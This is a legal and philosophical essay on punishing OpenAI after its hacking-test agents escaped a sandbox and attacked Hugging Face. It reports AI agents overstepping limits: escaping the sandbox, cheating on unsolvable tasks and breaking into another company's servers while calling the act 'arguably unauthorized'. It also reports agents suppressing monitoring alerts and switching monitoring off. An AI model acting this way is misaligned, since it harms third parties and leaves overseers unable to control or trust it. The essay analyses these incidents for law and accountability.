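There is some independent evidence that the attack was hard to foresee. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a scientist from the research group Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. One of the three, all of whom study dangerous AI professionally, later published an essay in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Still, someone can be surprised that hundreds of agents cooperated to break into a particular company without being surprised that some of them got out. The investigation, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,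 2026), covered what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. It wasn't designed to find out what OpenAI's managers knew, and it began after the signs in May.

### What executives' predictions prove

Even a plaintiff who proved all this would have shown only that OpenAI knew its agents might break into other people's computers. That could justify punitive damages in proportion to break-ins, but not punishment for a risk of mass death, because someone can be reckless about one harm without being aware of a much larger one. A boy who throws stones at windows is reckless about the glass, but if a stone cuts a gas pipe he didn't know was there, he wasn't reckless about the explosion.

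Statements by the leaders of AI companies fill part of this gap. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits that sued five developers in November quote these leaders at length. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Sam Altman said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would be created in the meantime. Elon Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

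These statements are useful as evidence because the speakers are at the top of their companies. Under the narrowest UK rule, or California's rule for punitive damages, a chief executive's awareness counts as the company's, so a court need not pool what several employees knew.

These public statements are much weaker evidence about any particular decision. Amodei was estimating how the whole future of AI would go, including what other companies, governments and terrorists might do with it. His 25% doesn't measure the risk Anthropic adds, let alone the risk one test adds. Altman's remark dates from before OpenAI existed and may have been partly a joke. A jury could also reasonably wonder whether an executive who warns that AI could end the world is admitting a risk or promoting his product, since the warning implies that the product is powerful. But it would be awkward for the company to argue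 in court that its chief executive hadn't meant what he told the public.

The connection between such a prediction and a test must therefore come from somewhere else, which raises a problem much like the bank's. The engineers know that the sandbox leaks, and the executives think that losing control of AI could be catastrophic, but possibly neither group believes that this leak, with this model, could lead to a catastrophe. The engineers may see it as a security bug, while the executives may assume that dangerous models are still a few years away. If so, pooling what they know would create an awareness of catastrophic risk that nobody at the company has. A stronger case would need one person who held both beliefs. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".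 A plaintiff would need to show that someone with that belief, and with enough authority to count, knew about the leaks in May or June.

Using predictions in this way might also discourage executives from making them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when companies publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, it becomes easier to claim that reasonable care requires those standards. It adds that openness helps responsible developers prove what they did. Those arguments concern negligence, which depends on what a careful company would have done. Recklessness depends on what the company itself believed, so an executive's candid warnings give a plaintiff evidence that silence would not. To avoid discouraging repairs, US courts normally don't let a plaintiff use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, but no similar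 rule protects honest warnings.

### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

A risk can be substantial without being probable. If a man holds a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers to a stranger's head and pulls the trigger, the stranger will probably survive, but the man is clearly reckless. The larger the possible harm, the smaller the probability needed for courts and ordinary people to consider the risk substantial. If a company tests how well its model can hack, and the test has a one-in-100-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 deaths. Few of us would forgive a company that knowingly accepted 80 deaths to run such a test.

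This reasoning can make too many acts reckless. If any chance above zero is substantial when the harm is extinction, then releasing a spelling checker might be reckless, because nobody can rule out a bizarre chain of events. The requirement of awareness limits this problem. A company is aware of a risk only if it has some reason to think the risk is real, such as a past escape, an evaluation result or a warning from its own researchers. Without such a reason, a probability of one in 100 million is arbitrary.

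Weil would have the jury decide what the company should have thought the risk was. That is an acceptable way to put a price on the risk, but it's a test for negligence. For recklessness, the jury has to determine what the company actually thought. A developer that put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, when a competent one would have said one in ten thousand, was badly wrong and may have been culpably careless, but it didn't knowingly run a risk of one in ten thousand.

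### Reasons for taking the risk

A surgeon isn't reckless if she performs an operation with a 20% death rate on a patient who will certainly die without it, because she has a good reason to take the risk. OpenAI also gives a reason for switching off certain safeguards during hacking tests. It says it needs to learn what a model can do at its worst before it can design protections for the public. California alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections", which is true on OpenAI's own account, but removing them for a test isn't unjustified in itself, just as crashing a car to test its safety isn't.

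A company with good reason to run a dangerous test should still contain the danger. The reason for removing safeguards doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer that it uses for its products on records from the incident, and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Monitoring doesn't make a model worse at hacking, so the test could have produced the same information with a monitor in place. The tasks were another avoidable risk. According to OpenAI's summary, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Agents that had no legitimate way to solve a task kept looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI worked this out afterwards, but a company that knew a precaution was easy and skipped it anyway has a poor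 excuse.

One possible excuse is that everyone does it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its reply to California, described the problem as a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed similar incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson 2026), METR has told Congress that many leading developers mainly rely on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to keep test models in check. This helps OpenAI a little, because the usual legal definition requires a reckless act to be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, and it's hard to call the industry's normal practice a gross departure. But a whole industry can behave badly, and the incidents elsewhere also weaken the excuse. Once one developer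 has announced that its agents escaped, the others can't say that they had no idea it could happen.

The most interesting defence is that the company sincerely believed it was reducing risk. Several frontier AI companies say, in some form, that very capable AI is coming whatever they do, and that the world is safer if careful people build it. Suppose a company believes that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if it stays in the race and 12% if it drops out and a less careful rival takes its place. It would then see itself as lowering a risk rather than creating one.

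If the belief is sincere, it is a good answer to the charge that merely developing AI is reckless. Lawyers usually take the facts as the defendant believed them and leave the jury to decide whether those facts would justify the risk. So a company's honest beliefs about its rivals count in its favour, but its opinion that profits are worth a few strangers' lives doesn't. An honest but foolish belief about the facts might be negligent, but it wouldn't normally be reckless.

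A company's belief that its work makes the world safer doesn't excuse a careless test. An ambulance service saves lives, and closing it would be a disaster, but a driver who reads his phone on the way to a patient is still reckless. The right comparison is between the company as it is and the same company with proper monitoring. If better monitoring would have delayed the test by three days, the company could use this defense only if it believed the delay was more dangerous than letting several hundred hacking agents run unobserved. I doubt that any company has recorded such a judgment.

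It is also fair to ask how the company came to hold its belief. A founder with $20 billion in shares has a strong motive to think that his company makes the world safer. That doesn't prove he is insincere, since most of us sincerely believe things that suit us. But a jury could look for signs that the company treated its belief as one that might be false, such as whether it wrote down what evidence would make it stop, whether it asked anyone outside to check that it really was more careful than its rivals, and whether managers listened when staff with relevant evidence disagreed. It is also hard to decide whose sincerity matters in a company, since the founders might believe the argument while the executives who schedule the tests think only about release dates.

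A dangerous race could continue with nobody to blame if each developer sincerely believed that dropping out would make things worse. Five developers might each think, correctly, that if they dropped out alone, someone worse would take their place. All five would then carry on, although the world would be safer if they stopped together. Tucker reports that Amodei has urged the industry to slow down, which is consistent with continuing while the others do. A retributivist has to accept that each company might then deserve no punishment for taking part in the race, however dangerous it is. A company could still deserve punishment for blocking an agreement to slow down, or for running tests that were more dangerous than the race required.

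### Arranging not to know

If recklessness requires awareness of a risk, a company might try to stay unaware by canceling evaluations that find dangerous abilities or telling staff not to put worries in writing. Courts have long refused to reward this. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 2011, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents without telling him it was a copy. He found no problem. The Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent, because it had believed there was a high probability of one and had taken deliberate steps to avoid finding out, which lawyers call willful blindness. An AI company would be doing much the same if it paid outside experts to certify its sandbox but withheld the records of earlier escapes.

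A company can't escape blame through willful blindness, because the person who arranges it must already suspect the truth. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on how to tell what a company knows when it relies on AI systems, distinguishes willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. A company is willfully blind if it avoids a procedure that would reveal the truth. It is reckless if it relies on a procedure despite clear evidence that the procedure is unreliable, or if it deploys a high-stakes AI system without any checks. It is negligent if it hasn't noticed that its way of gathering knowledge is defective, as when a medical AI has learned mostly from patients of one demographic group.

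By this standard, a developer gains little by not testing. Every frontier AI company has heard that models sometimes escape, so one that tested hacking agents with no checks on the sandbox would be disregarding a known risk, even if it didn't know how its own agents behaved. The rule that pools employees' knowledge is less helpful here, because it counts everything any employee notices and so gives a company some reason to have fewer people looking.

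Information that nobody has read is a harder case. The agents left records of their reasoning, and in one that OpenAI published, an agent about to attack Hugging Face wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that in an email, US federal law would probably treat it as the company's knowledge. But no court has treated an AI agent as an employee for this purpose, and it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI saw the line before the attack. The investigation also later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for breaking out of their tasks in this way. OpenAI had this evidence in its files, but people there may not have known about it.

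*Operational Agency* would charge developers with knowledge of the risks that a model's training data reflect, just as courts charge manufacturers with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal. That rule is sensible for compensation, but it only establishes what a company should have known. Someone who thinks punitive damages require desert should want more, such as proof that the company had the tools to read its agents' records, had reason to think the records contained something alarming, and chose not to look.

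Ignorance can also grow in a company without anyone planning it. Each team may learn that bad news delays a release and report a little less of it, until the people at the top hear almost none. No one has deliberately avoided the truth, so this isn't willful blindness, and under California's rule it probably isn't recklessness. A collectivist such as Bant could say that this habit is how the company itself avoids knowing. That is plausible if the habit is old and the leaders benefit from it, but such a habit is hard to distinguish from the ordinary disorganization of most large companies.

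The distinction is easier to draw after the first failure. In August OpenAI announced that it would centralize its incident response and strengthen its monitoring, after finding that what one team saw in May hadn't reached the leaders who needed it in July. Those leaders now know that their reporting line broke. If they left it broken, and another swarm escaped while a team had been watching it for six weeks, they could no longer defend themselves by saying they hadn't been told.

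## Should the people who made the decisions be punished instead?

If OpenAI's leaders did leave a broken reporting line unfixed, we could blame them as individuals without a theory of group agents. A court can find out what each of them knew and punish anyone who was reckless, without asking whether a company feels remorse or what a pension saver deserves. Sarokin and Hasnas want punishment to work this way, and individualists about responsibility think this is the only proper way.

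### The case for punishing people

Most objections to punishing companies don't apply to punishing executives. Executives form their own intentions, which Velasquez says companies can't do. They can also feel guilt, so criminal law can serve the purpose Sepinwall thinks it has, and victims who want remorse may get it. Sending an executive to prison may hurt her children, but the company's recruiters keep their jobs and its shareholders lose little.

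Punishing the executive who made the decision should also deter better than punishing the company. Suppose she owns 0.1% of a $500 billion company and will get a $5 million bonus if a new model ships by spring. A proper review of the sandbox would delay the model until summer. If skipping the review carries a 2% chance of a $1 billion penalty on the company, her expected loss through her shares is $20,000. Even if the penalty were certain, she would lose only $1 million, so she would still gain by skipping the review. A 2% chance of two years in prison might well change her mind.

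The prison term matters because an officer has to serve it herself, while someone else can pay her fines and legal costs. Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's fines if she acted in good faith and had no reason to think she was breaking the law, and insurers sell policies for her legal costs.

Weil wants those who impose risks to bear the cost, but punishing individuals can't achieve this, because no ordinary executive could pay the cost of a catastrophic risk. A retributivist needn't mind, because the aim is to give the executive what she deserves for what she knowingly risked.

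### Prosecution, position and pay

A chief executive has gone to prison for running a dangerous business. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Don Blankenship, who ran the company that owned the mine, went on trial for conspiring to break federal mine safety rules and for lying to investors. The jury convicted him only of the conspiracy, a misdemeanor, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he caused the explosion, but their case did depend on detailed mine safety rules. No comparable federal code governs how to contain an AI model.

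Prosecuting individuals under the federal hacking law is a poor substitute for punishing the company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July incident would produce something like an indictment with a confession attached. But an AI agent broke in, not the people at OpenAI. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a charge under the present statute.

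Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. He told Johnson that after several escapes no developer can plead ignorance. That is a good argument about recklessness but a weaker one about the hacking law, because a manager who knows that agents sometimes escape may not know that one is about to enter a particular company's servers. A prosecutor who charges a person also has to prove what that person knew, and can't use the rules that let a court pool the knowledge of many employees.

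The responsible corporate officer doctrine avoids the problem of proving knowledge by basing liability on the defendant's position. It comes from food and drug law, and the leading case is *United States v. Park*, a 1975 Supreme Court decision. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and rodents in a Baltimore one the following year, and wrote to him about both. Park asked his legal vice president about Baltimore and was told that the manager there was dealing with it. A later inspection still found rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Park as well. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. The prosecution didn't have to prove he knew he was doing wrong, although an officer who was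 powerless to prevent the violation has a defense.

Park's fine was $250, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa egg business, each got three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, though the government accepted that it had no evidence they knew the eggs were contaminated.

Congress could write a similar rule for AI developers. Prosecutors would then look for the people who had the authority to stop the hacking tests from restarting on 7 July, probably including OpenAI's chief executive. If he had read the warnings, passed them to the head of security and accepted an assurance that all was well, his position would be roughly the same as Park's. The rule would make chief executives read such warnings carefully. But it would punish people for conduct short of recklessness, so an individualist who adopts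 it can no longer claim that only the knowingly guilty suffer. A retributivist might accept a $250 fine on the ground that Park took the job and its duties, but three months in prison is much harder to accept.

Courts and boards can also recover executives' pay. Under a 2002 law, if a listed company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must return a year's bonuses and profits on share sales. Courts have applied this to officers who did nothing wrong. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses based on wrong figures, and companies may not reimburse the executives. Anthropic came under these rules when it listed in November. OpenAI is still private, so it is not yet subject to the exchange rule. Neither rule would cover a reckless test, because a test doesn't make the accounts wrong.

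A board can choose to go further. In 2017 the directors of Wells Fargo took back another $75 million from two former executives after staff opened millions of accounts customers hadn't asked for. In 2023 the Justice Department gave companies a reason to do the same, starting a three-year pilot program in which a company that recovered pay from wrongdoers could keep the money and subtract the same amount from its fine.

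The case for punishing individuals depends on the law catching the right people. When the criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed drug company executives in the early 1980s, some told him about a "vice president responsible for going to jail", who took the risk for a few years and then moved to a safe post. An engineer who emailed a warning is also easier to convict than a director who never read it, because the email is evidence that the engineer knew of the risk.

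Punishing individuals can also reduce safety by discouraging them from disclosing mistakes. Pilots in the US can report their own mistakes to a confidential system and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, because regulators would rather hear about a near miss than punish it. Much of what the public knows about escaped AI agents comes from developers searching their own records, and staff who feared prison would search less eagerly. Recklessness is a sensible threshold for punishment, since the pilots' protection doesn't cover deliberate violations either.

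### Pettit's shortfall

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, because she had sailed with her bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked thought he had seen the crewman on his way to close them. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and the company had dismissed requests for one. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But when the company and seven people stood trial for manslaughter, the judge ordered the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and prosecutors dropped the case against the other two.

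Philip Pettit uses this disaster to argue that punishing only individuals leaves a shortfall in responsibility. Each person may have a decent excuse, such as ignorance, pressure or a reasonable belief that a colleague had done the checking, that reduces their fault, sometimes to nothing, even though the group as a whole could have prevented the harm. Pettit also worries that if we never blame groups, people will learn to organize them so that no member is ever much to blame.

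He also argues that treating a careless company as responsible may push its members to build better procedures, just as parents sometimes treat a teenager as responsible a little before she is because it helps her become so. That may be a good reason to blame a company, but it doesn't show that the company deserves it.

The argument fits a large AI laboratory better than it fits a ferry, whose crew could at least have looked at the doors. Suppose that three teams each approve a test of a model's hacking skill:

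| Team | What it knows | Why it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The model tries to break out in 1 run in 100 | The sandbox should stop the few attempts there are |
| Security | 1 attempt in 200 gets through the sandbox | Attempts are rare |
| Release | The test needs 10,000 runs | The other two teams have approved the model and the sandbox |

The chance of an escape in any one run is 1 in 20,000. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is about 39%. Someone who knew all three figures and started the test with no extra precautions would be reckless. But no one in the laboratory knew more than one of them, and each team relied on the others, as its job description required. OpenAI gave a similar account of early July, saying that no one in charge had put together what different teams had seen.

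### Bad luck, bad design or a guilty company?

An individualist can reply that the total blame doesn't have to match the size of the harm. Two doctors who have never met each prescribe a drug that is safe by itself, and the combination kills the patient. The death is terrible and was preventable, but we don't invent a third doctor to blame. Likewise, if each of the three teams acted reasonably, the escape was bad luck or the result of a badly designed approval process, and the remedy is a better process.

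The comparison isn't quite fair to Pettit. The two doctors had no shared procedure, whereas the laboratory ran a single test approved under its own procedure. If both doctors worked at one hospital and entered their prescriptions in one system, the patient's family would want to know why the hospital hadn't noticed. Hugging Face could reasonably complain to a laboratory like this, "You had all three numbers," but the complaint would make little sense addressed to any one team.

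The individualist will then ask who designed the approval process. If a manager had the teams sign off separately, knowing that nobody would multiply their figures, she was reckless and there is no shortfall. If it didn't occur to her, she was careless and deserves some blame, but not enough for serious punishment. Pettit agrees that people can be responsible as designers of a group. A real shortfall remains only if nobody designed the process, as when three small teams in a start-up grew into three departments and kept working the same way. That is probably common in companies that have grown as fast as the AI developers.

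Pettit is right that punishing only individuals can leave some guilt unpunished. But his argument is hard to use in support of punitive damages, because if the company is guilty and no person is, everyone who pays is innocent. The spillover was 85% in the earlier illustration of a $1 billion penalty, and it would be 100% in a pure shortfall case. Punishing a company is therefore most unjust to the people who pay when there is no guilty person to punish instead.

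The shortfall also tends to disappear after the first failure, because someone then gets the job of fixing the process. If she knowingly doesn't fix it, she can be punished for the next escape.

### Penalties that name the company and reach people

Some remedies condemn the company but try to put the burden on those who can change it. John Coffee proposed the equity fine, which a company pays in new shares, partly to answer what he called the deterrence trap. He imagined a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. It could pay at most $10 million, so if the chance of being caught is below 10%, the expected fine is always less than the gain. A fine in shares can be larger, because a company's shares are usually worth more than the cash it can raise, since their value includes its expected future profits.

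Coffee also thought that an equity fine would worry managers, because it would reduce the value of their own shares and options and give one holder a large block of shares. That holder might help a hostile bidder take over the company and replace the managers. The threat of a takeover would be weak at the AI companies, where founders, or in OpenAI's case a foundation, would keep control. Managers there would have little to fear from a takeover unless a court gave the new shares unusual voting rights.

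In *Is it time for a corporate 'death penalty'?*, Edelman proposes a harsher version, in which courts could transfer between 15% and 100% of a company to its victims or a trust for them, so that they could help elect the directors. She would reserve this for wrongs that might send a person to prison. At Anthropic, 15% would be worth about $165 billion. For the worst cases, Edelman proposes liquidation, with the protections that employees, creditors and customers get in an ordinary insolvency. If an AI developer were liquidated, its models would be among its most valuable assets. Unless the court ordered them destroyed, they would be sold to the highest bidder, who might be less careful.

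Courts can also appoint an outside monitor to check for a period of years that the company keeps its promises, or order specific changes to how it works. California's suit seeks such changes as well as the surrender of profits. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

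These orders have a mixed record. After a gas pipeline owned by the utility PG&E exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people, a court fined the company $3 million, the legal maximum. It also imposed five years of probation with a monitor, and made PG&E do 10,000 hours of community service and advertise its crimes. During the probation, PG&E's power lines started the 2018 Camp Fire, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. When the probation ended, the supervising judge said it had failed to rehabilitate PG&E.

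A court-appointed monitor who relied on an AI company's dashboards could also miss what the court had sent her to look for. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked senators to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees. Embedded evaluations would work better than reading reports, and they don't require a conviction first.

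These remedies fall on different people, and only some of them punish anybody:

| Remedy | Who bears it | Is it punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in new shares | Existing shareholders, including managers who own shares | Hardly, if the company's plans go ahead unchanged |
| Recovered bonuses | The executives who got them | Yes for an executive at fault, otherwise it only returns pay |
| Monitor | Managers lose some control, and shareholders pay the fees | Mostly supervision |
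| Ordered safety changes | Staff whose projects slow down, and shareholders if profits fall | Only if the order also sets the company back for what it did |
| Surrender of profits | Shareholders | No, it cancels a gain |

Recovering bonuses from the executives at fault comes closest to what the individualist wants, and the public verdict can still name the company. But the company would then be found guilty without being punished, which may not satisfy someone who thinks it deserves a setback of its own. A one-year ban on unsupervised hacking tests would be such a setback, but a judge would have to understand the work well enough to ban the right activity.

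### What lawmakers and officials proposed

In September, Hawley asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, about rogue AI agents at a congressional hearing. Tucker reports that Patel said the bureau should go after people who created such models with "the intention to commit a criminal act", but couldn't punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal later altered. Like an individualist, Patel would pursue guilty people, but he requires intent, which excludes recklessness. Under that standard, the FBI would have nobody at OpenAI to pursue. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, was less specific and said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

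Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they introduced it that day, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. It was still a proposal when Lopez (2026) described it in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* on 25 November.

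The accounts also differ on how much fault the bill requires. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a more detailed Taiwanese news report, says that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute.

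If that summary is accurate, the bill could make a merely negligent developer a criminal. Every frontier AI company already knows that its agents can hack, because it tests them for that ability, so the argument in court would be almost entirely about whether the precautions were reasonable. For a retributivist, recklessness, the term Hawley used, is a much better basis for a crime than negligence.

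The bill appears to target both companies and people. According to 葉, Murphy said that executives as well as companies should face punishment, possibly including prison. Hawley talked about the makers of a defective product, who are usually companies.

Most of the other proposals apply to companies:

- Ohm wants Congress to let victims of agents' attacks sue the companies that develop or deploy them. He would also impose strict liability when such an attack causes death or serious injury, according to LaCasse, which would make companies pay without anyone having to show that they deserved it.
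- Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).
- Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have a House bill that would create security standards for companies that use agents, described by Sabin (2026) in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Fines could reach $20 million a day, as Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports, so a company would have to break the rule for 50 days to owe $1 billion.

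The White House preferred to seek safety commitments from AI executives, who signed a set on 29 September that President Trump called "morally binding". According to Roll Call, the document makes "every company" responsible for developing its technology safely, so the duty falls on the companies even though their executives signed.

The Hawley-Murphy bill is the main proposal that could send an executive to prison for a test like the one in July. It couldn't apply to the July test itself, because the US Constitution forbids Congress from criminalizing an act retroactively.

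## Can punitive damages be justified without desert?

Even if the individualists are right that no company can deserve punishment, a court might still have a good reason to make an AI company pay more than its victims lost. Similarly, a city may charge a factory for polluting a river without blaming it. Economists developed one such reason long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Paying for the harms that never reach court

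Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should normally award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a company's carelessness causes accidents that each do $100,000 of harm, but only one in four leads to a successful lawsuit, because the other victims never learn who hurt them or can't afford to sue. If courts award only compensation, the company expects to pay $25,000 per accident, so it won't spend $60,000 to prevent one. If courts award four times the loss, it expects to pay a quarter of $400,000, or $100,000, so it will spend the $60,000.

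The rule sets total damages at the harm divided by the probability of liability, so a one-in-ten chance means damages of ten times the loss. If every harm leads to a successful suit, the rule allows no punitive damages, however badly the defendant behaved. Awards can also be too large. If courts awarded ten times a $100,000 loss when the chance of liability was one in four, the company would expect to pay $250,000 per harm, and would spend up to that much to prevent a loss of $100,000.

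Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, reasoned this way in 2003 when he upheld awards to a brother and sister bitten by bedbugs at a Motel 6 in Chicago. Each had won $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Posner wrote that someone who gets away with half his wrongs should pay double for the others. But the motel had known about the bedbugs and rented out the rooms anyway, so he did not have to decide whether deterrence could justify punitive damages without blame.

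OpenAI has publicly disclosed about a third of the losses of control it has counted. If only the disclosed incidents could lead to lawsuits, and all the incidents did similar harm, the rule would roughly triple the damages in each suit. The right multiplier could be smaller, because OpenAI also warned victims privately, or larger, because victims who know what happened may not sue. Hugging Face, for example, knows and has not sued. Even so, tripling the cost of rebuilding some servers gives a sum far below anything Weil has in mind.

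Polinsky and Shavell were more doubtful about using damages to punish companies. Punitive damages punish an individual defendant directly, but when a company pays, the guilty employees are often no worse off, and the shareholders and customers suffer instead. This objection doesn't defeat the argument from deterrence. But if the employees who took the risk don't pay the award, it can deter them only if the owners respond by changing how they supervise, pay or fire them.

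### From missing plaintiffs to missing money

A company can also escape liability because it doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion, with no insurance, runs a 1% risk of doing $40 billion of harm. The expected harm is $400 million, but the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so it expects to pay only $100 million. Its incentives are the same as if three in four victims never sued. Once the harm is enough to bankrupt the company, as Weil wrote in Noema, further harm doesn't affect its finances.

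The ordinary multiplier does not work here, because quadrupling the award would mean demanding $160 billion from a company with $10 billion. In the case of extinction, the probability of liability is zero, so a multiplier that divides by that probability is undefined. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore moves the missing $300 million of expected liability to near-miss lawsuits, which the company can afford. Weil calls this pulling the expected liability forward.

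Like Polinsky and Shavell, Weil wants to make the company's expected payments equal the expected harm. But they multiply the damages for a harm that happened, while he would charge for one that may never happen. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his article, he concedes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks.

Weil told Filan that the best reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone deters too little, which can be true even when the defendant did nothing reckless. A careful developer's powerful model might still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, which nobody could pay for. Its rival might ignore every warning but have a weak model that could never do more than $50 million of harm, which the rival could easily pay for. If both had a minor accident that revealed these risks, the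 careful developer would owe $10 million in punitive damages under Weil's formula and its rival would owe none. These amounts would be absurd as punishments but ordinary as prices, since a careful airline also pays more for insurance than a careless bicycle courier.

Justifying punitive damages without desert is Weil's best reply to the retributive objection, because his argument never relied on desert. But the reply only works if he avoids comparisons that bring desert back in. When Filan asked whether criminal law does anything similar, Weil mentioned attempted murder, which carries a longer sentence than an assault that causes the same injury. But the attempted murderer gets the longer sentence largely because he meant to kill. A better comparison is a landlord whose premium goes up after a small kitchen fire reveals dangerous wiring throughout the building. The insurer is charging for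 the fire that could have happened, without judging the landlord's character.

### Markel's three awards

Dan Markel, in *How Should Punitive Damages Work?*, thought that courts confuse themselves by using one award for several purposes. He proposed that states replace punitive damages with three separate awards:

- Retributive damages would punish the defendant for reprehensible conduct.
- Deterrence damages would make the defendant bear costs that it would otherwise escape.
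- Aggravated damages would make up for the insult to a victim's dignity, where ordinary compensation leaves it out.

In Weil's hypothetical drug trial, the people whom an AI system tricked and coerced into taking a dangerous drug would have a good claim to aggravated damages. Hugging Face probably wouldn't, because a company's dignity is hard to insult. Weil's proposal fits best under deterrence damages.

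In *Retributive Damages*, Markel (2009) designed the retributive award as a kind of civil fine, most of which would go to the state. The fine would be a percentage of the defendant's wealth, or of a company's net value, and the percentage would rise with the reprehensibility of the conduct. The defendant would also give up any remaining profit from the wrong, pay the plaintiff's lawyers, and pay the plaintiff a modest fixed reward for bringing the case. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, even 0.1% would be $1.25 billion. A retributive award could therefore be as large as one of Weil's, though its justification is completely different.

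Markel's design covers companies, but he didn't settle whether it makes sense to impose retributive damages on them, leaving that for a later article. If companies can't deserve punishment, a state can still use his scheme by dropping the retributive award for them and keeping the other two.

Markel defines retributive punishment as a setback that the state forces on a defendant because of an offence, as a condemnation. Weil's awards are forced setbacks, but under strict liability there may be no offence and the court needn't condemn anybody, so they aren't retributive punishment by this definition.

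Because retributive damages punish, Markel would give defendants facing them stronger procedural protections than in an ordinary civil case, though weaker ones than in a criminal trial. He thinks deterrence damages don't call for all of these protections. Separating the two could therefore give a developer more protection against a retributive award of $1 million than against a deterrence award of $8 billion. Its employees could fairly object, since they care more about the size of the loss than about its moral meaning.

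### Diamond's compromise

Many people want punitive damages to both deter and punish. Peter Diamond built a mathematical model of the award they should seek when a defendant has recklessly disregarded a risk, in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages* (1997). Exxon, which was then fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, paid for the research.

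In the model, society counts the benefit of the company's activity, less the cost of precautions and accidents. It also counts a loss whenever a company pays more or less than people think it deserves. The company considers only its own costs, so it takes more precautions when it expects to pay more. Suppose an accident costs 100 and people think a reckless company should pay 200 in all, including compensation. The best total depends on how often accidents lead to liability:

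| Chance that an accident leads to liability | Best total for deterrence alone | Best total for desert alone | Best total overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100 | 200 | Between 100 and 200 |
| One in two | 200 | 200 | Above 200 |
| One in four | 400 | 200 | Above 200 |

When liability is certain, compensation alone makes the company careful enough. Adding punitive damages achieves some retribution but makes the company too cautious, so the best total is a compromise. In the middle row, a total of 200 is best for each aim on its own, but the best total for both together is higher because half the accidents go unpunished, and preventing an accident also prevents that injustice.

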